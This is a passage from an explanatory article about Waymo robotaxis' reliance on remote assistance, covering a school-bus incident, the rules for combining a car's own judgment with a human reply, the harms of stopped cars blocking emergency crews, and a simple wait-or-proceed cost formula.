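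Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading, so human drivers did no better. Four of them passed before the agent replied, which might have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. The investigators have not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The incident came after Waymo had installed the software fix in its December school-bus recall. The car did stop at first, and moved only after the reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their software can reject bad advice. A car requests help with questions its software can't settle, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply. It can reject a suggested path that leads into a wall, but a "No" about flashing lights doesn't contradict anything else the software has established.

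In the report, the senator also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely. The concern about licences applies to Waymo's staff abroad, and this agent was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter because the bus was standing still with its signals on.

The rule for combining the two sources probably mattered more. The car had enough evidence to stop and ask, but a single "No" overrode it. The reply could not have released the car if the rule had been to stay stopped whenever either source indicated a school bus with active signals. But the car would then wait behind every parked school bus that its software could not classify confidently. A compromise is to accept a "yes" from one agent and require a second person to confirm a "no". That would have added perhaps half a minute in Austin. The second check would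 not be fully independent, because both people would be looking at the same video.

After the blackout, Waymo made its vehicles ask for fewer confirmations. A confirmation adds little at a dark traffic light, where the software knows the correct default. Asking for fewer would be dangerous at a school bus, where the confirmation is needed to establish whether the default applies.

### Why stopping is not always safe

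A car that stops when in doubt avoids driving into danger, but it may create danger for others. During the blackout, according to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. On a freeway the main danger is a collision, as on US 101 in October 2025.

Where the car stops matters a lot. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that an unanswered request should not affect safety because the truck would, for example, pull off the freeway. The software must then find a suitable place and get there without help. In San Francisco, some cars instead waited at the junctions.

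Smith writes that if a car waiting for help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably a more accurate label for the system than Level 4. He has been urging SAE International for several years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

An immediate stop in the lane is sometimes right only at first. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica came to rest in the travel lane almost at once, and a remote agent later directed it to the kerb. Staying put protects a person who may be lying in front of the car, but once the person has moved away, the stopped car is mainly an obstacle.

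Stopped cars can also become harder to move. The Star reports that on 4 July 2026, traffic for San Francisco's fireworks trapped several Waymo cars until their batteries ran out and kept tow trucks from reaching them. It took two hours to clear the cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the company's event response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle remotely, and even that team can't once the battery is flat.

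Lawmakers have focused on communication with emergency crews. A California law required operators to provide, by July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments also want to send notices of areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software. KQED reports that the company's representative could not commit to that at the March hearing. Such notices would keep cars away from a fire even if nobody answered the phone, as long as the network carrying them still had power.

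Software could also limit how long a car waits. Let s be the harm that a stopped car does per minute, g the harm expected from proceeding without an answer, and w the number of minutes the car expects to wait. Proceeding is the better choice when

w × s > g

If crossing a dark junction slowly carries as much expected harm as blocking it for two minutes, a car should wait for an answer that will take ten seconds but cross if the queue for answers is 13 minutes long. The car could get the length of the queue from the company's computers. For a possible school bus, g is so large that the car should wait as long as children might be crossing.

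The harm per minute also rises if an ambulance is approaching or if dozens of other cars from the same fleet have stopped nearby, because the stopped cars together can close a route that one car would only narrow. A car that calculates s as if it were alone will therefore wait too long in a blackout.
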